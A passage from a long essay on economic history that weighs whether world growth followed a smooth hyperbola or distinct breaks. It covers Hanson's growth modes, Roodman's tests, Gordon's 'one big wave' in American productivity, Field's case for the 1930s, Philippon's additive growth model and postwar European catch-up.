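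Nielsen is right that a hyperbola can look like a long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff. But his plot of one divided by output makes even large gaps between the curve and the data hard to see in recent years, because it squeezes all the large recent values into a narrow strip near zero. His fitted curve, which reaches infinity in 1972, understates growth during the Second Industrial Revolution. From 1870 to 1913, growth on the curve rises from 1.0 to 1.7 percent a year and averages about 1.3 percent, while the Maddison estimates he fitted it to average 2.1 percent. From 1913 to 1950, the curve averages about 2.7 percent and the estimates 1.8 percent.

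Nielsen's argument against a takeoff also depends heavily on how he defines one. He is arguing against the economist Oded Galor, who describes a sudden escape from stagnation, and he counts only a change from stagnation to growth, not one from slow growth to fast growth. By his own fits, growth sped up about fourfold in Latin America between 1500 and 1600 and in Africa around 1820, and it had a temporary boost in Asia around 1950. Most people would call at least some of these changes breaks. In Western Europe, Nielsen finds that growth fell below its hyperbola from about 1900, in the middle of the period that is supposed to contain the singularity.

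### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) also covers the whole of human history, but explains growth as a series of exponential modes instead of a smooth curve. It fits these modes to 54 estimates of world product going back to 2 million BC. In Hanson's account, a new mode takes over when a faster-growing activity within the old economy becomes large enough to set the growth rate of the whole economy.

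In the simplest version, world product is the sum of several exponentials. The slower-growing terms start out larger, and each faster-growing term eventually overtakes them. Hanson got a good fit with four terms and a visibly much worse one with three.

His alternative keeps three modes but lets the transitions between them be sudden or gradual. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

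(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The faster mode takes over almost at once when a is large, and very slowly when a is close to zero. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, four-exponential fit | Largest term from | Doubling time, three-mode fit | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
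| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

These figures come from the May 2000 version of the paper, which Hanson revised that October. The abstract of what appears to be a later version still reports both fits, but it gives the doubling time of a possible next mode in days rather than weeks, so some of the underlying numbers may have changed.

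The Second Industrial Revolution is a separate step in the four-exponential fit but not in the three-mode fit. In the four-exponential fit, the steam-age economy doubles every 58 years from about 1730, and an economy that doubles every 15 years overtakes it in 1903. In the three-mode fit, the first and second industrial revolutions are early stages of a single transition that was only half complete in 2020.

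The two fits match the data about equally well. Each has eight adjustable parameters, and their average errors are 1.8 and 1.7 percent. Hanson prefers the three-mode version, partly because he cannot say what the 58-year mode was. He suspects that it only stretches out a transition that a plain sum would make too quick.

Even in the fit that gives the Second Industrial Revolution a step, the step is modest. The doubling time shortens by a factor of about 4, compared with 15 for the step around 1730 and 270 for the coming of farming. The change is also gradual. In 1903, the term that doubles every 15 years becomes larger than the previous term in the sum. Calculating from that year, it accounts for less than a tenth of world product in 1840 and about nine tenths by the late 1960s. The step therefore takes well over a century and covers both the Second Industrial Revolution and the mid-century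 boom.

Hanson suggests that the industrial mode consisted of a network of specialists sharing knowledge, which also points to a slow start. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. If this network was the new mode, it had existed for 150 years before it determined the growth rate of the whole economy, and the laboratories and corporations of the 1870s would be a later stage in its growth.

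In a rough test, growth since Hanson wrote has been slower than both the three-mode and four-exponential fits predicted. In the three-mode fit, the growth rate is a weighted average of the rates of the old and new modes. It is about 2.5 percent in 1900, 4.2 percent in 1973 and 5.5 percent in 2020, and rises toward 11 percent. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay from 2004, Hanson still expected the doubling time to fall slowly from 15 years to about six. Instead it lengthened, to about 19 years between 2000 and 2019. The four-exponential fit, in which growth levels off at a little under 5 percent, came closer. The mid-century boom is the only period since 1870 that a 15-year doubling time describes well.

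Growth may not be exponential even within a single mode. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If a measure starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent over fifty years. If TFP grows this way, part of the slowdown after 1973 would need no special explanation, and a growth mode would be a period of gradually falling percentage growth.

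### How good the early figures are

In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel criticized the case for a smooth curve. He argued that the figures for early history are too poor to support the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. Radiocarbon research, which uses the number of dated remains as a rough guide to population, also suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. As with industrialization, these regional jumps could add up to a smooth curve for the world.

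Nielsen fitted separate hyperbolas to Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. They reach infinity in different years, from 1915 to 2040, and some change course along the way. If each region followed its own curve, one straight line for the whole world is partly a coincidence, although Nielsen did not intend his fits to show this.

Roodman largely agrees with the critics about the quality of the data. He notes that scholars have repeatedly copied and adjusted earlier population estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A database that climate modellers use gives an uncertainty of 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who produced the most widely used early figures, admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

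Estimates of early output are weaker still, because they are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per head. Roodman assumes that income per head moved with population between the dates for which Maddison provides figures, so his series shows it falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer. DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His method gives a substantial rise in income between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

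Hanson's series has DeLong's problems and one of its own. For the period before 500,000 BC, Hanson uses a published estimate of half a million people. Roodman multiplied the land area and population density given in the original article and got 9.65 million, nearly twenty times as many. This discrepancy affects only the hunting mode. DeLong's (1998) adjustment for new kinds of goods matters more for the industrial modes. DeLong multiplied the growth of output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, and Hanson uses the adjusted series. Spread evenly over two centuries, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Without it, a 15-year doubling time becomes about 18 years. Roodman leaves it out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and nobody has adjusted for that.

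### Replies to Garfinkel

Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to output, which means that B equals 1, but a singularity only requires B to be above zero. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. When he scaled all the early figures down or up by their full stated uncertainty, B moved only to 0.49 or 0.62, and the median blow-up date only to 2050 or 2043. This check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it does not cover the possibility that the estimates for AD 1000 are too high and those for 1500 too low.

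He also asked what it means for a series of steps to fit better. Almost any curve fits if one treats the misses as noise, so a fair comparison needs a stated theory of the noise. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped shape Alexander's argument, pointed out that Hanson's curves have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three. The extra numbers should make them fit more closely, so Hanson's comparison of a 1.8 percent average error with 10 percent for the best hyperbola overstates the curves' advantage.

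But Christiano conceded that farming might have caused a real jump, since the food people grow can overtake the food they find. He thought people had too many stories about jumps in the past ten thousand years, none of them convincing. He did provisionally accept Garfinkel's view that the records cannot show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

The best evidence against Roodman's growth model comes from his own tests. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700, then simulated many possible paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. He then added the 1820 figure and repeated the exercise for 1870, and added the 1870 figure and repeated it for 1913. Each time, according to Open Philanthropy, actual output was above the 90th percentile. After 1990, it was persistently low compared with the simulations.

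The 1820 result is weak evidence on its own. Roodman gives it a two-tailed p-value of about 0.1, so if the model were right, a surprise at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. Three such results in a row are stronger evidence, because if the model were right and the results independent, the chance of such a run somewhere among his 14 test dates would be roughly one in a hundred. The 1913 result bears most directly on the Second Industrial Revolution. Even a model that already included the growth up to 1870 would have predicted less growth over the next 43 years than occurred. But the model also underpredicted growth in the two earlier intervals, so the 1913 result does not single out 1870.

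A simpler calculation with Maddison's growth rates gives a similar result. World output roughly doubled between the midpoints of 1820–1870 and 1870–1913. With B at 0.55, its growth rate should have risen by a factor of about 1.45, from 0.93 percent to 1.35 percent. The table shows the same calculation for each later period, starting each time from the previous period's actual growth rate.

| Period | Expected growth, percent a year | Actual growth, percent a year |
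|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1973 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 1973–2001 | 8.4 | 3.1 |

Growth from 1870 to 1913 was about one and a half times what a smooth acceleration would have produced. The boom of 1950–1973 looks equally exceptional in the table only because it is compared with the decades of war and depression before it. If the projection starts from 1870–1913 and skips those decades, the expected rate for 1950–1973 is 5.3 percent, slightly above the actual rate. On the hyperbolic view, then, growth was moderately above the expected path in the late nineteenth century, close to it during the boom, and far from it after 1973.

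### What the record can settle

Roodman's statistical tests on the long record decisively reject constant exponential growth, and no plausible error in the ancient figures would change that result. The record also shows that the world economy stopped accelerating sometime between the mid-1950s and the 1970s. This is evidence against the view that the hyperbola still describes the present, although Roodman does not rule out that the slowdown is only a pause.

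Maddison's data cannot show whether growth before 1700 sped up smoothly or moved between modes with constant growth rates. They include world output estimates for only five dates before 1820: AD 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700. An error of 25 percent in the 1700 figure would change the estimated growth rate from 1500 to 1700, about 0.2 percent a year, by more than 0.1 percentage points. A gentle acceleration and no acceleration are both well within that margin of error.

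The figures for the years after 1820 are much better, but the world totals are still too far apart in time to distinguish one long transition from two shorter ones. The best chance of dating a break is to use annual figures from a single country that led the world in productivity, which for most of this period was the United States.

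## The case for one large wave: American productivity from 1870 to 1973

Productivity in the United States grew slowly in the late nineteenth century, fast in the middle of the twentieth, and slowly again after about 1972. Robert Gordon calls this "one big wave". In his account, the inventions of the Second Industrial Revolution produced the surge, which ended once Americans had gained most of their benefits.

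### The size of the wave

Gordon makes the case most fully in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reports the book's estimates of TFP growth and of the share of labor productivity growth that TFP explains. Dividing the first by the second gives labor productivity growth. All rates in the table are in percent a year.

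| Period | Labor productivity | TFP | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The remainder, in the last column, is the contribution of extra capital and better-educated workers, and it hardly changed in 124 years. TFP growth quadrupled after 1920 and fell by two thirds after 1970, which accounts for the whole wave. An investment boom would have raised the remainder instead.

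In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (2000), Gordon found that TFP grew about as slowly in the two decades before the table begins as it did after 1972. The standard data in that paper show a wave that peaks between 1928 and 1950. Gordon then corrected the data for changes in workers' schooling, age and sex, for the shift from buildings to equipment, for machines that firms kept longer when they were investing little, and for government-owned capital that helped private production. The corrected wave is flatter and starts in 1891, about thirty years from the starting date in Gordon's later work. The end of the wave is much firmer, because the corrections made the slowdown after 1972 worse, with TFP growing by only 0.1 percent a year from 1972 to 1996.

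The steady growth of American income per head since 1820 is compatible with a wave in productivity, because income per head also depends on how much people work. Hours per person fell during the wave, as the working week shortened and teenagers stayed at school, and rose after 1970, as more women took paid jobs. Growth in output per hour therefore varied much more than growth in income per head.

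Gordon attributes the wave to four clusters of inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and medicines, and communication and entertainment. Each cluster includes later products that depended on the original inventions, as interstate highways and supermarkets depended on the engine. He also suggests that American restrictions on immigration and imports, beginning in the 1920s, contributed by raising wages, which gave employers a reason to save labor. This incentive weakened when the country reopened its markets.

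### Gains that could happen only once

Gordon argued in 2012 that many of the gains "could happen only once". A country can move its people from farms to cities only until nearly everyone lives in a city. American women used to carry tons of water a year, and piped water permanently ended that work. Central heating and air conditioning made homes comfortable all year, leaving little to improve. The fall in child mortality was also a one-time gain, as DeLong told Cowen.

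This explains why each gain faded but not why the total did, since new inventions could have supplied new gains as the old ones ran out. Gordon's argument therefore also depends on the claim that recent inventions are narrower than those of what he calls the "special century" and do less for living standards. The New York Review of Books summarizes his view of recent inventions this way. In his 2000 paper, he wrote that the four clusters together dwarfed the information technology revolution.

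He also holds that official statistics understate the gains from the earlier inventions, partly because new products enter price indexes late. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a new appliance costs $1,000 when it first appears and $300 by the time they add it to the index, the index omits the 70 percent fall in price, and estimates of real output therefore omit much of the growth in the number of appliances. Electric light is the classic example of a price fall that the indexes missed.

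The other reason is that much of what improved had no price. When a family gets running water, its water bill counts as output, but being spared the hours and backache of hauling buckets does not. A child's survival adds nothing to output that year, however much it matters to the parents.

Unmeasured gains make the wave larger only if they were larger then than they are now, and free online services are missing from the output statistics too. Still, it is hard to think of anything since 1970 that matters as much to a household as running water or the survival of its children. Many of the unmeasured improvements began well before 1920, so including them would probably move the start of the wave closer to DeLong's date of 1870.

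All this supports a singularity in the transformation sense better than the productivity figures do. But in a 2014 paper, Gordon uses historical examples to argue that people can forecast technology 50 or even 100 years ahead. If people in 1870 could have foreseen the main features of life in 1940, the change was enormous but not a singularity in that sense.

### Why the wave came so late

Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory first used an electric motor a year later. Yet American TFP growth did not pick up strongly until after the First World War. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos everywhere except in the economic statistics. He compared the delay to the puzzle of the 1980s, when computers were spreading but productivity was barely growing.

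His explanation starts from how factories used power, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes in detail. In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft stopped a whole room of machines, and sometimes the entire factory.

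The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the next arrangement, called group drive, each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft, so a workshop could run while the rest of the plant was idle. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Finally, under unit drive, every machine got its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

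Unit drive saved energy, but the fuel or electricity for driving machinery usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. The main benefit was the freedom to rearrange the factory. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed between them and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. Factories no longer needed heavy roofs to carry the shafting, and single-story plants became practical. In 1901, an engineering professor who had collected manufacturers' reports said that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same workers, machines and floor space.

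Those figures came from early adopters, who had reason to be pleased, but statistics for all manufacturing later moved in the same direction. The table's two productivity columns are indexes with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
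| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929, American factories increased their output by 64 percent with slightly fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. Output per hour rose 72 percent, compared with 12 percent in the previous ten years, and output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. Better methods must account for most of these gains, though some of the improvement was recovery from wartime disruption, which had held productivity down in 1919.

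Two kinds of cost explain why owners waited. David stressed the cost of giving up a working factory. In a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, he says the delay was largely because replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for steam and water power was unprofitable. Suppose an old plant, already paid for, makes a product for $90 in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant needs only $75 for these, but its building and machines add $20. Switching would raise the owner's cost from $90 to $95, so the owner will switch only when the old plant wears out or the new one gets cheaper.

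Manufacturers also lose expertise when they switch to a new technology. In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) built a model in which manufacturers are reluctant to abandon what they know about their existing plants, and those who adopt the new technology spend years learning to use it. The model produces slow adoption and a delay in growth similar to the actual one.

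A much cruder example shows how the delay arises. Suppose every old plant produces 100 units an hour. A new plant starts at 80 while its workers are learning, improves by 5 a year and levels off at 150. If 5 percent of plants switch each year, average output per hour first falls and returns to 100 only in the ninth year, when 45 percent of plants are using the new technology. The average reaches about 124 by year 20 and 150 by year 34, when growth stops. In this example, one invention produces a delay, a surge and a slowdown, the same shape as Gordon's wave.

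A model that can reproduce the delay doesn't prove that learning caused it. Plant records would be the natural way to test this, but the original returns of the Census of Manufactures have not survived, so *Gains from factory electrification*, a 2025 paper, uses factory reports that North Carolina published between 1905 and 1926.

### How much of the wave the great inventions explain

Gordon never calculated how much each of his four clusters added to growth. Bakker and colleagues did so for 1899 to 1941, using new estimates for 38 industries. They multiplied each industry's TFP growth by its share of the economy and added up the results for the industries that belong to Gordon's clusters. Those industries accounted for 38 percent of American TFP growth.

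Even that figure depends on counting all shops and wholesalers as part of the clusters, on the grounds that they relied on trucks and telephones. Without them, the share is 21 percent. The three industries that added most were wholesale and retail trade, railroads and farming. They were less glamorous than other industries of the Second Industrial Revolution, but they were so large that modest improvements in them counted for a lot.

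An industry-by-industry count can miss gains that an invention brings to its users, so the economists also compared industries by how much they used the new equipment. In manufacturing, productivity had sped up more in industries that installed more electric motors or other equipment from the clusters. Adding these effects raises the clusters' share of TFP growth to 50 percent in the 1920s and 56 percent in the 1930s. Electricity alone accounts for only about 14 percent of growth in the 1920s, when manufacturers were rebuilding the factories David described.

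Bakker and colleagues conclude that the inventions did not dominate growth, and they give more credit to American competition, research and education. Between 1900 and 1938, the share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 to 68 percent. American firms also scrapped old machinery more readily than European ones. This is a fair correction to histories that attribute all the growth to four technologies. It weakens Gordon's argument less than it seems to, because the count does not credit those technologies with productivity gains in farming, some of which came from tractors and artificial fertilizer. But if growth had such broad causes, the exhaustion of four inventions is a weaker explanation for why it slowed nearly everywhere after 1973.

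### Was the peak in the 1930s?

The economic historian Alexander Field has argued since 2003 that the fastest technical progress of the twentieth century came during the Great Depression. According to Econlib's (2011) review of his book *A Great Leap Forward*, the United States produced 33 to 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929 with about the same amount of labor and capital. That is productivity growth of 2.4 to 2.8 percent a year.

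Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, puts the rate at almost 3 percent for private business outside farming and names three main causes. Factories finished converting to electric power, employment in industrial research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940, and governments built highways, bridges, dams and airports, which especially helped transport and distribution. Field also rejects the common belief that wartime production taught American industry the skills behind the postwar boom. Manufacturing productivity plummeted between 1941 and 1945, as car makers and others switched to weapons they had never made, and most of what they learned was useless after the war. Gordon, by contrast, says both the Depression and the war spurred innovation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of his book.

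Field's original comparison used estimates that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961. Kendrick made little allowance for better schooling, so his estimates of TFP growth were too high. Official postwar figures do account for schooling, and Bakker and colleagues recalculated the prewar figures in the same way. The table gives TFP growth in the private economy, in percent a year.

| Period | Kendrick | Bakker and colleagues; official figures from 1948 |
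|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1919–1929 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1929–1941 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1948–1960 | – | 2.0 |
| 1960–1973 | – | 2.2 |
| 1973–1989 | – | 0.5 |
| 1989–2000 | – | 1.0 |
| 2000–2007 | – | 1.4 |

The 1930s narrowly beat both postwar periods with Kendrick's figure but narrowly lose with the new one. Field also argues that the economy was still not running at full capacity in 1941, so measured productivity understated what it could do. Correcting for this would add nearly half a percentage point a year and put the 1930s back in first place. But the correction relies on an unemployment rate of 9.9 percent, which counts people on government work programs as unemployed. Without them, the rate was about 6 percent. Factory wages also rose by 10.6 percent in 1941, which is hard to explain if the economy still had a lot of slack. The 1930s therefore probably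 don't hold the record, though they come surprisingly close.

The closeness of these numbers matters more for the shape of the wave than their ranking. TFP growth roughly doubled after 1919, rose slowly from 1.6 to 2.2 percent over the next half-century, and then fell by more than three quarters. The postwar boom in the United States continued a surge that began between the wars. Field's case that the Depression decade belongs to that surge holds whichever set of estimates is right.

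### Testing for breaks

Averages like these depend on where the historian starts and ends each period. In *The Breaks in per Capita Productivity Trends*, a Banque de France study, Maury and Pluyaud (2004) criticized Gordon for choosing his periods by hand, and used a statistical test to find the dates instead. A computer fits a straight trend to the series, tries every possible date at which the slope could have changed, and keeps the date that leaves the smallest errors. If the improvement is larger than chance would plausibly produce, it searches for further breaks and stops when no new one passes the test.

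The test finds two breaks in American output per worker from 1890 to 2002. One version fits trend lines to the level of productivity, and in it growth rises from 1.3 to 2.5 percent a year in 1922 and returns to 1.3 percent in 1967. The other version uses yearly growth rates and puts the first break in 1933, when growth rises from 1.1 to 3.0 percent. It also dates the slowdown to 1967, and quarterly data give 1966. Both dates are several years before the oil shock of 1973, to which many economists attribute the slowdown.

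These dates are imprecise. Maury and Pluyaud report ranges that have only a 66 percent chance of containing the true date, because the usual 95 percent ranges were too wide to be informative. Two versions of the same test give dates eleven years apart. The slowdown of the late 1960s also does not fit well with the high TFP growth of 1960 to 1973 in the previous table, although very fast growth early in that period could have hidden a slower end.

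Gordon's wave survives the test well, but it is a poor example of a singularity in the growth-break sense. That kind of singularity requires the new growth rate to last, and growth returned to exactly its old rate. The lasting effect was a very large one-time gain in the level of output, spread over two generations. After 45 years of growth at 2.5 percent instead of 1.3 percent, output per worker in 1967 was about 70 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. With the other version's figures, the gain is nearly 90 percent.

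### Growth by equal amounts

The economist Thomas Philippon, whose later paper with Jones and López-Salido also found that TFP rises by constant amounts, thinks there was no slowdown to explain. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that economists have been comparing productivity with the wrong benchmark, a constant percentage rate. In his model, TFP rises by a constant amount b each year:

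A(t+1) = A(t) + b

With American TFP set at 1 in 1890, he finds that b was 0.017 until 1933 and has been 0.057 since. The growth rate in any year is b divided by the level of TFP, so it falls as the level rises. The table shows the growth rates calculated from his figures.

| Year | TFP | Amount added each year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933, before the break | 1.75 | 0.017 | 1.0% |
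| 1933, after the break | 1.75 | 0.057 | 3.3% |
| 1953 | 2.89 | 0.057 | 2.0% |
| 1973 | 4.03 | 0.057 | 1.4% |
| 1993 | 5.17 | 0.057 | 1.1% |
| 2019 | 6.65 | 0.057 | 0.9% |

TFP rises by the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls from 3.3 to 0.9 percent. (Philippon puts the 2019 level at about 8, which is more than his yearly increases add up to, but the pattern is the same.) In his model, labor productivity rises by a larger amount each year than the year before, because higher TFP makes more capital worth buying, although its growth rate also falls.

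Any smooth curve can look good on the data used to fit it, so Philippon tested the two models on data not used to fit them. He fitted both to 1947–1983 and used them to predict TFP up to 2019. The constant-percentage model predicted far too much growth, while the constant-amount model came close. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 on, and the constant-amount model was more accurate for every country.

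That is strong evidence against steady exponential growth, but it doesn't fully explain the American slowdown. The figures in the table imply that TFP growth should have averaged about 1.7 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.2 percent from 1973 to 2007. The official figures that Bakker and colleagues use average 2.1 and 0.8 percent, so Philippon's model predicts a little under half of the fall. The comparison is rough, because his main series counts better schooling as part of TFP and the official one does not. When he takes schooling out, he too finds that the yearly additions to TFP shrink slightly. He also warns that they could shrink in future if the twentieth century's gains in education cannot be repeated, which is close to Gordon's argument about gains that happen only once.

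Philippon tests for breaks in American TFP growth and finds only one. His best estimate of its date is 1933, with a realistic range from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. For earlier centuries he uses British income per head as a rough stand-in for TFP and finds breaks around 1650 and 1830. Dividing the new yearly increase in TFP by its level at the time gives initial growth rates of 0.35 percent a year for the 1650 break, 0.8 percent for 1830 and 3.3 percent for 1933. He attributes the 1933 break to electrification, and by this measure it was four times as large as the 1830 break, which came with the railways.

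Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, accepts the twentieth-century evidence but not the long-run model. In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, he points out that growth over many centuries has been faster than exponential. Straight-line growth can fit that record only if the breaks become larger and closer together. Philippon suggests that breaks occur at random, with a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year. That gives one every 100 to 200 years on average, with no tendency to become more frequent. He also offers no theory of how large a break should be. The model therefore relies almost entirely on the breaks to account for long-run growth but does not explain them.

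Crawford also asks why computers have not produced a break of their own. Their effect may be late, as electricity's was. Maury and Pluyaud found that growth in American output per hour rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in 1995, but that increase is small compared with the one in the 1930s, and Philippon's test does not detect it. Crawford notes that if Philippon is right, economists should ask whether the next major technology is overdue, not why growth is slowing.

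### What a break around 1930 means for 1870

None of these American tests could have found a break in 1870, because the data start in 1890. But if 1870 had begun an era of fast productivity growth in the leading economy, growth should have been fast from 1890 to 1920. Gordon estimates that TFP grew by 0.5 percent a year in that period, and Bakker and colleagues estimate about 0.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1919, which is no faster than Britain's best rate during and after the Industrial Revolution. Philippon's British series, which does cover 1870, has no break there.

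DeLong's world index could still have jumped in 1870, because it rises when more countries industrialize and when population grows, and neither requires faster progress in the leading country. The two dates may also mark the beginning and end of the same delay. Electric power, the research laboratory and the modern corporation all appeared within about thirty years of 1870, and the factories David studied show why these innovations took another generation or two to raise output per hour. Field's figures suggest a similar delay for laboratories, since American industry employed only about 6,000 people in research as late as 1927.

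Those who defend 1870 as the turning point can therefore argue that the causes of the fast growth date from then. But the American record does not support the claim that growth itself jumped in 1870. In the United States the jump came some fifty years later, and the fast growth ended within another fifty. Both dates are hard to reconcile with DeLong's account, in which productivity doubles every generation from 1870 to 2010.

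## Whether the postwar boom in Europe and Japan was a new break or catch-up

Income per person in Western Europe grew by just over 4 percent a year from the early 1950s to the early 1970s (Crafts 2012, *European Growth in the Age of Regional Economic Integration*). In Japan it grew about twice as fast. Economic historians call these years the Golden Age. The United States has never sustained even the European rate for a whole generation.

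If the postwar boom in Europe and Japan was a new break, something had raised the growth rate that every advanced economy could reach, and growth should also have sped up in the United States, the leading economy. If it was catch-up, Europe and Japan were adopting methods that Americans already used, which costs less than inventing them. In that case, the countries furthest behind should have grown fastest, each should have slowed as it closed the gap, and US growth need not have changed.

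### Thirteen countries since 1890

Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014) made the fullest comparison in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*. They assembled figures on output, hours worked and capital for the G7 countries, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland, Australia, Sweden and Norway, and combined six of these countries to represent the euro area. Where records allowed, they subtracted war damage from each country's capital. They counted every hour of work as equal, so gains from better schooling appear as total factor productivity (TFP).

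Like Maury and Pluyaud, they looked for trend breaks with a test devised by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, which fits a chain of straight lines to the logarithm of productivity:

log productivity = a + b₀t + b₁(t − T₁)⁺ + b₂(t − T₂)⁺ + … + error

Here t is the year and T₁, T₂ and so on are the break dates. The term (t − T₁)⁺ is zero before T₁ and afterwards equals the number of years since T₁, so b₁ is the change in the growth rate at T₁.

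Suppose productivity grows by 1 percent a year for 20 years and then by 4 percent a year for the next 20. On a log scale, a straight line from the first point to the last overstates productivity in year 20 by about a third, while a line with one bend in year 20 fits exactly. Bergeaud and his colleagues required at least seven years between breaks in the annual data, and five in the quarterly data they used from 1960.

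The years around the world wars were too disrupted for this procedure, so the economists allowed productivity to jump to a new level during each war and added a break at the end of each one. The postwar break in Europe and Japan was therefore built into the test rather than detected by it. The test is informative about when the boom ended, but much less so about how suddenly it began. It would also show a gradual acceleration as one or more sharp bends.

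The table shows growth before the First World War, in percent a year, and the breaks in labor productivity between 1945 and 1980.

| Area | Labor productivity growth, 1890 to First World War | TFP growth, same years | Postwar breaks to 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1966 (slower) |
| Euro area | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1974 (slower) |
| Japan | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1956 and 1968 (faster), 1973 (slower) |
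| Britain | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1959 (faster), 1973 (slower) |

Bergeaud and his colleagues conclude that one big wave of productivity growth reached the United States between the wars, but Europe and Japan only after 1945. The wave was larger in the countries it reached later. Bergeaud (2024) calculates that labor productivity in the euro area quadrupled between 1950 and 1980, growing about 4.7 percent a year.

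Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat have continued to extend their database, *Long Term Productivity*, which now covers 23 countries, and reviewed all its historical sources in February 2026. *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends* (2018), an update with figures to 2016, again found that the productivity wave reached other regions several decades after the United States, with a slightly shorter lag in Britain.

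### Who grew fastest

Maddison's estimates of income per head allow a direct test of the two explanations. In the table, growth is in percent a year, and Germany includes both East and West.

| Country | Income per head in 1950 (US = 100) | Growth, 1950–73 | Income per head in 1973 (US = 100) | Growth, 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 8.1 | 69 | 2.1 |
| Italy | 37 | 4.9 | 64 | 2.1 |
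| Germany | 41 | 5.0 | 72 | 1.6 |
| France | 55 | 4.0 | 79 | 1.7 |
| Britain | 73 | 2.4 | 72 | 1.9 |
| United States | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 1.9 |

Apart from Britain, the pattern fits catch-up almost exactly. Japan was furthest behind and grew fastest, Italy and Germany came next, and France followed. All four slowed sharply once they were much closer to the American level.

The American figure of 2.5 percent gives the idea of a new break a little support, since it is above the country's long-run average of about 1.7 percent. But productivity in the United States, the leading economy, did not speed up as much as a new break would require. Bergeaud and his colleagues find that American output per hour and TFP both grew by around 5 percent a year after 1933 and more slowly after the war. The 5 percent includes the rebound from the Depression, but even the estimates that start from 1929 show TFP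 growing only slightly faster after the war than in the 1930s.

For France, Germany and Italy, a simple rule fits the figures fairly well. Each year, a country closes about 4 percent of its gap with the leader, with the gap measured as a natural logarithm:

follower's growth = leader's growth + 4% × log(leader's income ÷ follower's income)

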